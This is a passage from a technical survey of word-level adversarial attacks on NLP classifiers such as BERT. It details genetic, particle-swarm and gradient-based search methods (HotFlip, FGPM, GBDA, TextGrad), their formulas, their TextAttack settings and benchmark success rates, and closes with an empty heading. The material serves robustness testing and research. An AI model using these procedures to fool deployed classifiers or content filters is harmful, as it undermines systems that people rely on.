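The SNLI result is more impressive than it looks because the 25% limit allows only two replacements in a hypothesis of average length, which is nine words. The attack also had to turn entailment into contradiction or the reverse, and a switch to "neutral" didn't count. For IMDB, Alzantot and colleagues limited the reviews to 100 words, less than half the average length.

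The paper's main evidence for keeping a population is a comparison with a baseline that applies Perturb repeatedly to a single text. The baseline's success rate on reviews was 45 percentage points lower than the population-based attack's, and it changed more words. On SNLI the baseline never succeeded within the limit, so the paper reports no figures for it there.

However, the baseline also had far fewer attempts. With at most 20 replacements in a 100-word review and four candidates for each, it needs about 80 queries, while the genetic attack can use almost 5,000 on a difficult text. Some of the gap would probably disappear if the baseline were restarted 60 times with different random choices. The paper reports neither this test nor a run without crossover, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from merging texts. When Yoo and colleagues later gave the genetic attack and simpler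 attacks the same search space, the genetic attack's advantage largely vanished.

Twenty volunteers labelled the sentiment of 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. They also compared 100 altered reviews with the originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, close to the middle of the scale, though Alzantot and colleagues call the difference small. The labels are better evidence, and they suggest that most of the attack's 97% success rate reflects genuine errors by the classifier. Nobody checked the entailment pairs, where a near-synonym is more likely to change the correct label.

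The printed examples include genuine errors on both tasks. The attack changed "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "horrific acting, horrific plot", made a few similar changes, and moved the classifier from 78% confidence in "negative" to 60% in "positive". In an SNLI pair, the premise describes a girl in shorts and a tank top fishing at a pond, and the hypothesis describes a girl in a dress looking off a cliff. After the attack changed "dress" to "skirt" and "cliff" to "ravine", the model wrongly labeled the pair "entailment".

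In another successful attack, the classifier was only 50.5% confident that a review calling a film's idea "trite" was negative, and replacing that word with "petty" changed its prediction. A success rate gives this case the same weight as one where the classifier was initially 98% confident.

### How a particle swarm moves through texts

Particle swarm optimisation was inspired by flocks of birds. Each particle moves through a space with a velocity, drawn both to the best place it has found itself and to the best place any particle has found. In the original method, positions and velocities are ordinary numbers, which does not work for words. Zang and colleagues redefined both:

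- A particle's position is a whole text. At each place in it stands either the original word or one of that word's candidates.
- Its velocity is a list with one number per word. The sigmoid function turns each number into a probability that the word changes when the particle moves. A velocity of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, 1 gives 0.73 and −1 gives 0.27.

The score of a text is again the model's confidence in the chosen wrong label. The search uses 60 particles and at most 20 iterations, the same settings as the genetic attack:

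1. Replace one random word in each of 60 copies of the original, and give each copy random velocities between −1 and 1.
2. Score every text. Record the best text each particle has reached and the best text of the whole swarm. Stop if any current text gets the wrong label.
3. Update every velocity with the formula below.
4. Decide at random whether the particle moves towards its own best text. If it does, copy each word from that text with the probability that the word's velocity gives.
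5. Do the same with the swarm's best text.
6. Decide at random whether to mutate the particle, which means replacing one more random word. Then return to step 2.

The formula for the velocity v of one word is

new v = ω × v + (1 − ω) × [I(own best, current) + I(swarm's best, current)]

where I compares the words that two texts have at that place. It is 1 if the words are the same and −1 if they differ. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search, so old velocities count for less and less. The probability of a move towards the particle's own best text also falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while that of a move towards the swarm's best rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The particles therefore explore separately at first and gather around the best text later.

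In the review above, suppose a particle and its own best text both have the word "stale", but the swarm's best text has "dated". The two comparisons give 1 and −1, which cancel out. In the first iteration, ω is 0.77, so an old velocity of 0.4 becomes 0.31, which gives a 0.58 probability of copying "dated" if the particle moves towards the swarm's best. The probability of that move is 0.23, so the chance that "stale" becomes "dated" in this step is about 13%. In the nineteenth iteration, when the probability of the move is 0.77, the chance would be about 40%.

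The sign of I looks wrong in the printed formula. When a word differs from both best texts, I is −1 in both comparisons, which lowers the velocity and makes the particle less likely to copy the better word. With the same numbers as before, the probability of copying is 0.46, and it would be 0.68 with the signs reversed. Only the reversed version pulls a particle towards the best texts, as it is meant to. Anyone who reimplements the attack from the paper should check the sign against the released code.

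In the particle swarm attack, the probability of mutation is 1 minus twice the share of words already changed, and never less than 0. It is 73% with 2 of 15 words changed, 50% with a quarter changed, and zero once half have changed. The genetic attack calls Perturb on every child, no matter how many words have already changed. It carries only the fittest text into the next generation intact, whereas the particle swarm attack stores the best text each particle has found.

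### Results of the particle swarm

Zang and colleagues tested the swarm in the same experiments as their candidate sources, which used texts of 10 to 100 words and limited changes to 25% of the words. Their full attack combines the swarm with candidates from HowNet. The last two columns give the success rates of both population searches with WordNet candidates, so only the search method differs.

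| Target | Full attack: success (%) | Full attack: words changed (%) | WordNet, swarm (%) | WordNet, genetic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 100.0 | 3.7 | 98.7 | 95.5 |
| BiLSTM, SST-2 | 93.8 | 9.1 | 79.2 | 73.0 |
| BiLSTM, SNLI | 73.4 | 11.7 | 61.8 | 51.4 |
| BERT, IMDB | 98.7 | 3.7 | 96.2 | 92.9 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 91.2 | 8.2 | 80.9 | 78.4 |
| BERT, SNLI | 78.9 | 11.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 |

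The full attack fooled both models on nearly every review, changing on average no more than about four words. With the same WordNet candidates, the swarm beat the genetic algorithm by 2.5 to 10.4 points and changed slightly fewer words in every case. Zang and colleagues also varied the number of iterations and the population size. The swarm stayed ahead throughout, and its lead was largest with few iterations or a small population.

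On SST-2 and SNLI, HowNet's longer lists improve the full attack more than the swarm does. Against BERT on SST-2, for example, the lists added 10.3 points and the swarm added 2.5.

On SST-2, 72.0% of the full attack's successes against BERT and 70.5% of those against the BiLSTM kept their original label. Multiplying these figures by the success rates gives valid adversarial examples for about 66% of the sentences with either model. On a scale from 1 (machine generated) to 3 (human written), the altered sentences scored 2.21 for BERT and 2.18 for the BiLSTM, not significantly different from the originals' 2.30.

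In one SST-2 sentence, a reviewer complains of a film's "complete and utter lack of tension". The swarm changed "lack" to "dearth", and the BiLSTM or BERT model under attack switched its prediction from negative to positive, clearly an error. A printed SNLI example is much weaker evidence. The premise says that a woman is holding a dog's leash, and the hypothesis says that a man is holding the leash of someone else's dog. The model originally predicted "entailment", which must also be the dataset's label, since the attack used only correctly classified pairs. After "dog" became "canine", the model predicted "contradiction". Most readers would choose "contradiction" for both versions, so the attack counts as a success here only because the dataset's label is doubtful.

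### Drift through repeated substitution

In the genetic attack as published, Perturb looks up the neighbours of the word currently in the text. If it picks the same position twice, the second replacement is a neighbour of the first and may be far from the original word. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, call this semantic drift.

The distance limit applies to each swap separately, so it does not limit the total distance from the original word. For vectors of length 1, a distance of 0.5 is an angle of about 29 degrees. Four swaps in the same direction can therefore pass 90 degrees, the angle to which counter-fitting pushes known antonyms. The search is likely to favor such swaps because, if the attacker wants the label "negative", each step from "good" towards "bad" is likely to raise the fitness.

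Jia and colleagues tested how far such chains reach by grouping every word with its neighbours, their neighbours and so on. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in a single group, which contained "good", "excellent", "bad" and "terrible". Drift therefore has no natural limit, but some of these chains may be too long for a search of 20 generations, so the result doesn't show how often drift spoils an actual attack.

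Their repair draws the candidates for each position from the neighbours of the original word and forbids replacing the same word twice. They also changed the language-model filter, which had kept the four best words in the current text. The new filter compares each candidate with the original word in the original sentence, looking at up to six words on either side, and rejects the candidate if the log-probability falls by more than 5. With natural logarithms, this still allows a word that makes the passage almost 150 times less probable.

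Fixing the candidates in advance saves time, because the language model no longer has to score new texts in every generation. It also makes the search space well defined. In the original attack, changing one word could allow or forbid changes to others, so nobody could list the allowed texts without running the search. With fixed candidates, the search space is every combination of the allowed words, which is about 10^31 texts for the median IMDB review.

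The repaired attack still worked well on reviews. Jia and colleagues ran it with a population of 60 texts for 40 generations against normally trained models. On IMDB, a convolutional network's accuracy fell from 89% to 7.9%, a success rate of 91%. On SNLI, the accuracy of a model that adds up word vectors fell from 83% to 40.5%, a success rate of 51%. The IMDB result shows that an attack can fool a normally trained model on most reviews without drift. The figures do not isolate the effect of drift, because the repaired attack ran for twice as many generations as the original and had no limit on the share of changed words.

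Changing one word was sometimes enough to cause an error. The convolutional network classified "I've finally found a movie worse than ..." as negative, but classified the same review as positive when "discovered" replaced "found". In another review the attack changed 15 words, and "The creature looked very cheesy" became "The creature seemed supremely dorky". Each replacement came from the original word's neighbours, so the rule against drift does not stop small shifts in tone from adding up across a text.

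The particle swarm does not have this problem because, at each position, it always chooses from the original word and that word's substitutes, however many times a particle has changed the word there.

### Crossover and later variants

Crossover can also produce a text that violates the constraints, even if both parents satisfy them. Suppose the similarity to the original must be at least 0.90, and two parents with different replacements each score 0.92. A child with both replacements might score 0.86. Yoo and colleagues found that the original versions of both population searches merged texts without checking the constraints again. In their own version of the genetic attack, if a child fails the check, the search retries crossover up to 20 times, then uses one of the parents instead.

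Jia and colleagues' fixed candidate sets make this check unnecessary for rules that apply to single words, because any mixture of allowed words also follows those rules. The check is still necessary for limits on the whole text, such as a minimum similarity or a maximum share of changed words.

Later attacks differ in how they handle repeated changes to the same word. An "improved genetic algorithm" by Wang and colleagues, which TextAttack includes, allows up to five replacements at the same position. This lets the search correct a poor early choice, but it prevents drift only if the distance limit applies to the original word. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) revises words more safely, with a mutation step that restores the original word before looking for a better synonym of it. This attack has access only to the model's labels, so it cannot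 use confidence as fitness. It starts from an altered text that already fools the model and uses similarity to the original text as fitness, which brings the text closer to the original over the generations.

Two more recent works use these searches but don't limit replacements to synonyms, so their results provide little evidence about robustness to synonym substitution. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) uses the particle swarm search from Zang and colleagues but replaces words with associated words that a reader has to trace back to the original. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) uses a genetic algorithm to vary questions to measure a language model's uncertainty. It replaces keywords with synonyms or with broader or narrower terms, or deletes them, and its crossover joins segments of different sentences.

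### Settings in TextAttack

TextAttack has ready-made versions of the original genetic attack, the one with Jia and colleagues' repairs, and the particle swarm.

| Setting | Original genetic | Repaired genetic | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts and generations | 60 and 20 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 20 |
| Candidates | 8 neighbours | 8 neighbours | HowNet |
| Language-model filter | Best 4, in the current text | Maximum fall of 5, against the original text | None |
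| Maximum share of changed words | 20% | 20% | None |
| Second change to the same word | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

None of these exactly reproduces the published attack. The library's "original" genetic attack already forbids changing the same word twice, so it cannot drift in the way Jia and colleagues describe. Its "repaired" version adds a 20% limit that Jia and colleagues did not use. Both genetic versions skip the constraint check after crossover, which the library's genetic search runs by default.

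The unit of the 0.5 distance limit is again uncertain. Alzantot and colleagues state that the limit is Euclidean, but TextAttack's code passes it to a setting named for mean squared error, which would allow more distant neighbours.

All three versions accept any wrong label, whereas the published genetic attack and swarm aimed for a particular one, so entailment is easier to attack with these versions. The swarm also lacks the paper's 25% limit on changed words and has no similarity check. To compare a result with Zang and colleagues' figures, a tester should at least count texts that exceed the 25% limit as failures.

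## Using gradients when the model can be inspected

The attacks described so far measure the effect of a replacement by trying it. An attacker who has the model's parameters can estimate the effect of each replacement before trying any.

A neural classifier receives each word as a vector, and its loss is a number that rises as the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. The gradient of the loss with respect to a word's vector gives the rate at which the loss changes as each coordinate increases. One forward pass (an ordinary prediction) and one backward pass (which computes the derivatives) give the gradients for every word in the text.

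The following example uses invented numbers and word vectors with two coordinates, though real ones have hundreds. Suppose a classifier is 0.80 confident that a review is negative. The review contains the word "dull", whose vector is (1.0, 1.0), and the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector is (0.6, −0.2). The loss therefore rises fastest when the first coordinate increases three times as much as the second decreases. Adding the whole gradient to the vector gives (1.6, 0.8).

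An attacker could use such a result directly in an image, since nearly any pixel value is valid. But a vocabulary is a finite set of points, and no word has the vector (1.6, 0.8). Rounding to the nearest word is unreliable. If "flat" lies at (1.6, 1.1), it may be the nearest word to the end of the full step, but a step half as long ends at (1.3, 0.9), where the nearest word is still "dull", so the text stays the same.

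### Matching the gradient's signs

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used only the sign of the gradient in each coordinate. For a given word, their attack checks whether switching to each word in a 10,000-word dictionary would raise or lower each coordinate. It picks the word whose changes best match the directions that hurt the prediction, then repeats this for other words until the label changes.

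The target was an LSTM that represented each word as a 128-dimensional vector and was trained on about 2,000 film reviews. It classified all of its training reviews correctly and 78.21% of the test reviews. The attack made it misclassify every training review by changing an average of 9.18 words per review, where the average review had 71.06 words. Papernot and colleagues don't report a figure for the test reviews.

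The attack doesn't require replacement words to preserve meaning or grammar. For example, it changed "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". The 100% error rate therefore shows that gradients can find influential words, but it is weak evidence about robustness to synonyms.

Using only signs also loses useful information, because a coordinate that barely affects the loss counts as much as one that affects it strongly, and a tiny movement counts as much as a large one.

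### Using gradients to rank words

*Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* (Samanta and Mehta, 2017) defines a word's importance by the effect of deleting it, much as TextFooler later did. Deleting every word in turn is slow for long texts, so the paper uses the negative gradient of the loss instead. Because the features are word counts, each word gets a single score. A positive score means that another occurrence of the word would lower the loss, which makes the word evidence for the correct label.

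The longer the text, the more queries gradient ranking avoids. *Breaking BERT* (2025), which ranks the words of tweets this way, counts two passes per tweet, whatever its length. However, a backward pass is not an ordinary query, and *WADBERT* (2026), which tests a detector of malicious web requests, warns against directly comparing a gradient-based attack's query count with a black-box query budget.

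After ranking the words, Samanta and Mehta's attack deletes influential adverbs, inserts adverbs before adjectives, or replaces words with synonyms, misspellings that are also real words, or genre keywords. A genre keyword is usually associated with the opposite of the review's correct label, but within the film's genre it is associated with the correct one. For example, "hilarious" is praise for a comedy but a complaint about a horror film.

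They attacked convolutional networks trained on IMDB reviews and on tweets labelled by the writer's gender:

| | IMDB, all candidates | IMDB, no genre keywords | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 74.53 | 74.53 | 63.43 |
| After-attack accuracy (%) | 32.55 | 57.31 | 50.10 |
| Texts whose predicted label changed (%) | 90.64 | 42.76 | 58.53 |

The last two rows seem to conflict, because changing 90.64% of the labels should leave an accuracy below 32.55%. The attack probably also altered texts the model had misclassified, and with two labels, changing a wrong prediction makes it right. If so, the success rates on texts the model originally classified correctly were about 89%, 40% and 57%.

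So more than half of the successes on IMDB depended on genre keywords, which need not be synonyms. Even the other candidates could change the meaning. In one positive review, "a real winner" became "a real whiner".

### Estimating the effect of a swap

A gradient can also score a particular replacement. If the loss changed along a straight line between two words, swapping one for the other would change it by

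(new vector − old vector) · gradient

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. This is called a first-order estimate. Here it is for three possible replacements of "dull", with the actual changes that a forward pass might find:

| Replacement | Vector | New minus old | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss | New confidence in "negative" |
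|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boring | (1.2, 0.5) | (0.2, −0.5) | +0.22 | +0.13 | 0.70 |
| flat | (1.6, 1.1) | (0.6, 0.1) | +0.34 | +0.58 | 0.45 |
| slow | (2.2, 1.6) | (1.2, 0.6) | +0.60 | +0.08 | 0.74 |

For "slow", the estimate is 1.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = 0.60. Matching signs would select "boring", the only word that moves in the right direction on both coordinates. The first-order estimate would select "slow", but only "flat" changes the label.

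The estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which developed it mainly for swapping letters. To combine several swaps, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising altered texts after each swap and recomputes the gradients for each. Keeping ten texts through three swaps takes about 30 forward and 30 backward passes. Running the model on 50 candidates for each of 20 words instead would take 1,000 forward passes for the first swap alone.

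Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip at the word level on a convolutional network trained on SST film reviews. Each replacement had to have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. They excluded stop words and other forms of the same word. With one or two swaps, HotFlip made the network misclassify only 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. One swap changed "good" to "terrific" in "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". The review is still plainly negative, so the error is genuine. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such cases were too rare to threaten word-level models much, but strict rules and a limit of two swaps would keep the number low for almost any model.

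### When the estimate misleads

Because the estimate is linear, it is accurate only close to the original vector, and synonyms can be far apart. It also tends to be larger for distant words, such as "slow" in the table, where it is least likely to be accurate. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020) instead uses the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the vector difference. The cosine doesn't depend on distance, which removes the bias towards distant words but also gives tiny and large steps in the same direction the same score.

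A more reliable remedy is to check the top candidates with a forward pass. The attack in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) uses the estimate to shortlist 50 replacements, runs the model on each and keeps the one with the best actual loss. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) does the same at each position, because the word with the best estimate may not be the best word. In the example above, checking the top two words would be enough to find "flat". Combining a quick estimate with an exact check is still standard for attacks on language models, as *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes.

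The estimates also apply to one swap at a time. Because words interact, an attack should recompute the gradient after each replacement.

### The Fast Gradient Projection Method

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, applied the estimate to synonyms. Their attack, FGPM, works as follows:

1. For each word, take the neighbours within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 in counter-fitted GloVe vectors. These candidate sets stay fixed, which rules out semantic drift.
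2. Compute the gradients for the current text.
3. Find the candidate with the highest first-order estimate for each word, then make the single swap with the highest estimate in the whole text.
4. Stop if the label has changed and fewer than 25% of the words differ from the original. Otherwise return to step 2, up to a maximum number of rounds.

FGPM runs the model on each altered text to see whether the label has changed, but it does not compute the actual loss for competing candidates.

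The targets were a convolutional network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM (which reads the text in both directions), each trained on AG's News, DBPedia (14 topics) and Yahoo! Answers. The table gives the accuracy on 200 AG's News texts and the total time to generate 200 adversarial examples. The second row is the sign-matching attack of Papernot and colleagues, restricted to synonyms.

| Attack | Convolutional: accuracy (%) | Convolutional: seconds | LSTM: accuracy (%) | LSTM: seconds |
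|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | – | 90.5 | – |
| Sign matching | 72.0 | 74 | 61.5 | 1,676 |
| Greedy search of Kuleshov and colleagues | 45.5 | 276 | 35.0 | 643 |
| PWWS | 37.5 | 122 | 30.0 | 28,203 |
| Improved genetic algorithm | 30.0 | 965 | 26.5 | 47,142 |
| FGPM | 37.5 | 8 | 31.0 | 29 |

FGPM was far more effective than sign matching, which suggests that the sizes of the gradient and the step matter as well as the direction. It was also faster because sign matching needed many more rounds.

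Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, FGPM was 12 to 77 times faster than the greedy search, and nearly 20 times faster in total running time. Its advantage over PWWS is harder to interpret because PWWS took over 200 times as long on the LSTM as on the convolutional network, while the greedy search took only about twice as long. Differences in the code, such as whether it sends candidates to the model in batches, may explain part of that gap.

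FGPM is faster but less effective than the improved genetic algorithm, which left classifiers with lower accuracy in all nine combinations, by 2.5 to 11.5 points. A slower search can therefore find successful substitutions for some texts on which FGPM fails.

### Optimising a distribution over words

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduces GBDA, an attack that handles the gaps between words differently. It gives the model mixtures of words during the search and converts these to real words at the end. If one position is 70% "dull" and 30% "flat", the model receives the weighted average of their vectors, (1.18, 1.03). Small changes to the percentages move this average smoothly, so the attack can use a gradient to choose those changes.

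1. Give every entry in the model's vocabulary a score at every position, with a high starting score for the original. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
2. Add random noise to the scores and sharpen the result, so that most of the weight usually falls on one entry. This step, the Gumbel-softmax, imitates drawing a real word but still allows gradients.
3. Feed the mixtures to the target model and compute a total made up of three parts: how far the correct label's score exceeds the best wrong one plus a margin, how improbable a language model finds the text, and how dissimilar it is to the original.
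4. Adjust all the scores to lower this total. The experiments used 100 rounds with 10 random samples each.
5. Draw up to 100 real texts from the final probabilities, and stop at the first that fools the model.

The entries are tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, so a sampled text can split into different tokens when it is tokenized again. Guo and colleagues found that this happened to about 2% of tokens, and they computed their accuracies after retokenizing the text, as any tester should.

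They attacked BERT and two other transformers, GPT-2 and the multilingual model XLM, with 1,000 texts per dataset. They also prepared distributions on GPT-2 and tried up to 1,000 texts from each on BERT, using only BERT's labels. The results for BERT were as follows, with the sentence encoder's similarity score in brackets:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | After using BERT's gradients (%) | After transfer from GPT-2 (%) |
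|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 95.1 | 2.5 (0.82) | 8.8 (0.69) |
| Yelp | 97.3 | 4.7 (0.92) | 2.6 (0.83) |
| IMDB | 93.0 | 3.0 (0.92) | 8.5 (0.92) |

On the same three datasets, GPT-2's accuracy fell to between 2.9% and 7.6%, and XLM's to between 0.1% and 5.4%. Oddly, the transfer attack did better on Yelp than the attack with full access to BERT. The transfer attack could try ten times as many texts, and its lower similarity score suggests that it also changed them more.

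Guo and colleagues compare their results with BERT-Attack, which reduced BERT's accuracy on AG's News to 10.6%. Li, Ma and colleagues had already published the same figure and query count for a BERT with a different clean accuracy, so the two attacks were probably not tested on the same model.

The larger problem is that GBDA has no candidate sets. Any token may replace any other, and although GBDA penalizes lost similarity, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. In a news item about Turkey's talks to join the European Union, GBDA changed "talks with Turkey" to "talks with Barcelona" and "European Commission" to "eurozone Union". In an entailment pair, it changed "There is no assigned value" for pesticide concentration to "There is varying assigned value". The premise mentions official limits "where available", so the model's new answer, "entailment", is defensible.

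GBDA took 20 seconds per example. It also needs a score for every vocabulary token at every position, which comes to three million scores for a 100-token text and a 30,000-token vocabulary.

### Gradients within fixed candidate sets

*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) also optimises probabilities, but limits each position to candidates from a masked language model. One set of probabilities determines which positions to change, and another determines which candidate to use at each. In every round, TextGrad samples 20 texts from these probabilities, averages their gradients, adjusts the probabilities and then brings them back within the limit on changed words. Once the attack succeeds, the loss term for fooling the model drops to zero, so the search can then focus on fluency.

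The experiments limited all attacks to changing 25% of the words (for TextGrad, the same number of tokens). These are the success rates against BERT, including a greedy search that used TextGrad's candidates:

| Attack | SST-2 (%) | MultiNLI, matched (%) | AG's News (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82.8 | 74.8 | 59.4 |
| HotFlip | 56.1 | 54.4 | 49.3 |
| GBDA | 85.7 | 93.4 | 70.3 |
| Greedy, TextGrad's candidates | 87.8 | 88.2 | 60.4 |
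| TextGrad | 93.5 | 94.1 | 74.5 |

TextGrad beat the greedy search by 2.5 to 14.2 points for each of three models on each of five datasets. Both used the same candidates, so this is good evidence that gradients can find successful combinations of substitutions that a greedy search misses.

The limits mattered even more. GBDA's success rate on AG's News was 70.3% here, compared with 97.4% when calculated from the accuracies Guo and colleagues report. HotFlip succeeded on 56.1% of SST-2 sentences, compared with 2% in its own paper's test on SST. Both attacks' success rates varied with the test conditions, though the limits may not explain all of these gaps because the target models also differed.

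Gradient attacks are also not always fast. On the short sentences of SST-2, TextFooler took 1.03 seconds per text, TextGrad 3.65 and GBDA 11.44. FGPM saves time because it needs only one gradient computation per swap, while TextGrad and GBDA average many samples over many rounds.

### When a tester should use gradients

Gradients are a sensible choice for people testing their own model, since they already have its parameters. *PivotAttack* (2026) still names HotFlip, GBDA and TextGrad as the main examples of this approach. For testing synonym robustness, an attack with fixed candidate sets is preferable to GBDA. Testers who use FGPM should also check its best few candidates exactly.

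Adversarial training, which mixes altered texts into the training data, needs new examples as the model changes, so an attack's speed matters more than finding every successful substitution. At the speeds in the FGPM table, attacking all 120,000 AG's News training texts once on the LSTM would take about 5 hours with FGPM, compared with 4.5 days with the greedy search of Kuleshov and colleagues.

For a worst-case estimate, a tester should run a gradient attack and a strong query-based one with the same candidates and constraints, and count a text as robust only if both fail. Relying on a single gradient attack can make a weak defence look strong. In Hou and colleagues' tests against a BERT trained with the ASCC defence, GBDA succeeded on only 27.7% of SST-2 sentences, while TextFooler, which uses no gradients, succeeded on 83.5% and TextGrad on 92.0%.

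## Comparing search methods and counting queries

A comparison of two search methods is fair only if both use the same candidate sets, constraints, target model, query budget, test texts and goal (any wrong label or one particular label). If any of these differs, a higher success rate may not be due to the search method.

Ready-made attacks rarely meet this standard, since each comes with its own candidate words and constraints. In *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples*, a page of TextAttack's documentation, the developers advise against comparing the library's attacks directly for this reason. Yoo and colleagues give an extreme example, *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, which claims a better search than the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues even though only the genetic attack had constraints to preserve meaning.

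### Greedy and genetic search under equal constraints

Morris and colleagues used TextFooler's greedy search and the genetic search to attack BERT on 1,000 MR sentences. They ran both searches under TextFooler's constraints, then under stricter ones they had set with the help of human ratings.

| Constraints | Search | Success rate (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy | 91.1 | 18.9 | 77 |
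| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0 | 17.2 | 3,226 |
| Strict | Greedy | 10.6 | 11.1 | 27 |
| Strict | Genetic | 12.0 | 11.0 | 4,432 |

The genetic search added 3.9 points under the loose constraints and 1.4 under the strict ones. Tightening the constraints lowered each search's result by more than 80 points, so on this dataset the constraints had over 20 times as much effect as the choice of search. With a thousand sentences, the 1.4-point gain could be due to chance. The genetic search needed 42 times as many queries under the loose constraints and 164 times as many under the strict ones.

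Genetic search succeeds more often, but it doesn't seem to change the meaning of the texts more than greedy search does. Under the strict constraints, human judges rated how well the altered texts preserved meaning at an average of 4.11 out of 5 for genetic search and 4.06 for greedy search.

The same paper gives 86.6% for TextFooler on MR. The gap between 86.6% and 91.1% is larger than the gain from genetic search, so anyone testing a new search method should rerun the old one in the same software instead of copying its published result.

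### Ten searches in three search spaces

Yoo and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind. They attacked BERT on Yelp, MR and SNLI and an LSTM on Yelp and MR, with 500 MR sentences and 1,000 texts from each of the other datasets. All attacks had to keep the part of speech and could change each word only once. The three search spaces were:

- neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, with a minimum of 0.9 for both the cosine of the word vectors and BERTScore (which compares two texts by matching their words' BERT vectors);
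- HowNet candidates, with a minimum BERTScore of 0.9;
- WordNet synonyms, with a minimum sentence-encoder similarity of 0.9.

A value of 0.9 is stricter on some of these scales than on others, so the benchmark can rank search methods within a search space but not the sources of candidates.

Several methods rank the words once and replace them in that order, as TextFooler and PWWS do. Full greedy search tries every candidate at every position after each replacement. Beam search does the same but keeps the best 4 or 8 texts instead of one. The genetic search and the particle swarm kept their original population sizes and limits.

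The table shows part of the results for BERT. Each cell gives the success rate in percent, followed by the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Search | Yelp, embeddings | Yelp, HowNet | MR, HowNet | SNLI, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9 / 61 | 72.3 / 279 | 48.8 / 49 | 18.3 / 5 |
| Ranked by gradient | 33.2 / 55 | 77.6 / 189 | 56.6 / 46 | 18.8 / 5 |
| Ranked by deletion | 33.7 / 189 | 91.9 / 364 | 53.6 / 59 | 18.5 / 22 |
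| PWWS order | 35.3 / 259 | 95.1 / 1,300 | 73.6 / 205 | 19.8 / 26 |
| Full greedy | 39.5 / 810 | 93.2 / 3,668 | 78.6 / 214 | 19.8 / 7 |
| Beam, 8 texts | 42.7 / 5,546 | 95.6 / 19,810 | 81.2 / 632 | 20.1 / 18 |
| Genetic | 37.6 / 5,098 | 89.3 / 11,015 | 80.0 / 1,670 | 20.0 / 78 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2 / 20,279 | 96.6 / 62,346 | 82.4 / 2,039 | 20.1 / 1,248 |

The choice of search method matters most when there are many allowed texts to choose from. On MR with HowNet, success rates ranged from 48.8% to 82.4% across search methods. On SNLI with embeddings, they ranged only from 18.3% to 20.1%, presumably because the limits left so few texts that even a random order found most of the successful ones. Changing the search space made a larger difference. With the same beam search on MR, attacks on BERT succeeded 21.8% of the time with embeddings, 65.8% with WordNet and 81.2% with HowNet.

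Across all 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space, the particle swarm's success rate averaged 1.2 percentage points higher than the wider beam search's. Nearly all of this gain came from Yelp, where it averaged 2.8 points, compared with 0.1 on the short texts of MR and SNLI. The swarm used 6.3 times as many queries, or 10.8 times with one extreme case included. It also changed more words. On Yelp with HowNet, for example, it replaced 6.1% of the words, while the beam search replaced 2.4%.

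The genetic search needed more queries than the wider beam search in 11 of the 15 combinations and had a higher success rate in only one. PWWS looks like a poor compromise, because it used more queries than full greedy search in 8 combinations and its success rate was 2.5 points lower on average.

Text length explains much of the difference in query counts. With W positions and T candidates for each, full greedy search makes up to W × T queries for every replacement. Longer texts usually need more replacements, so its query count grows with roughly the square of the length. Ranking the words first takes W queries, and each replacement then takes at most T. An average Yelp review is about 7.6 times as long as an MR sentence. With HowNet candidates, full greedy search used 17 times as many queries on Yelp as on MR, while deletion order used 6 times as many.

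### Success at a fixed budget

Yoo and colleagues also plotted success rate against the number of queries allowed per text, up to 20,000 on Yelp and 3,000 on MR and SNLI. On Yelp and MR, the ranking methods had the highest success rates at low query limits, but full greedy and beam search overtook them at higher limits. The genetic and swarm searches lagged behind. At the lowest limits, random order beat deletion order, because deletion order spends its first W queries on ranking and tries replacements only after that.

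SNLI was an exception, since ranking words there often used more queries than it saved. With embedding candidates, full greedy search needed only 7 queries per success, while deletion order needed 22. When few candidates pass the constraints, trying all of them takes fewer queries than ranking the words first.

They recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and a ranking method for longer texts or when time is limited. For the highest success rate on long texts, regardless of the number of queries, they suggest beam search or particle swarm search, which is also the better choice for a tester who wants a worst-case figure.

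In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger and colleagues (2021) found that simple rules, which choose nearest neighbours without querying the target model, achieved substantial success rates with about a tenth of the queries. In *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) developed a local search, which improves a text through small changes, and proved an approximation guarantee for it. Their proof doesn't require the diminishing returns that Lei and colleagues had assumed.

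### Where the queries go

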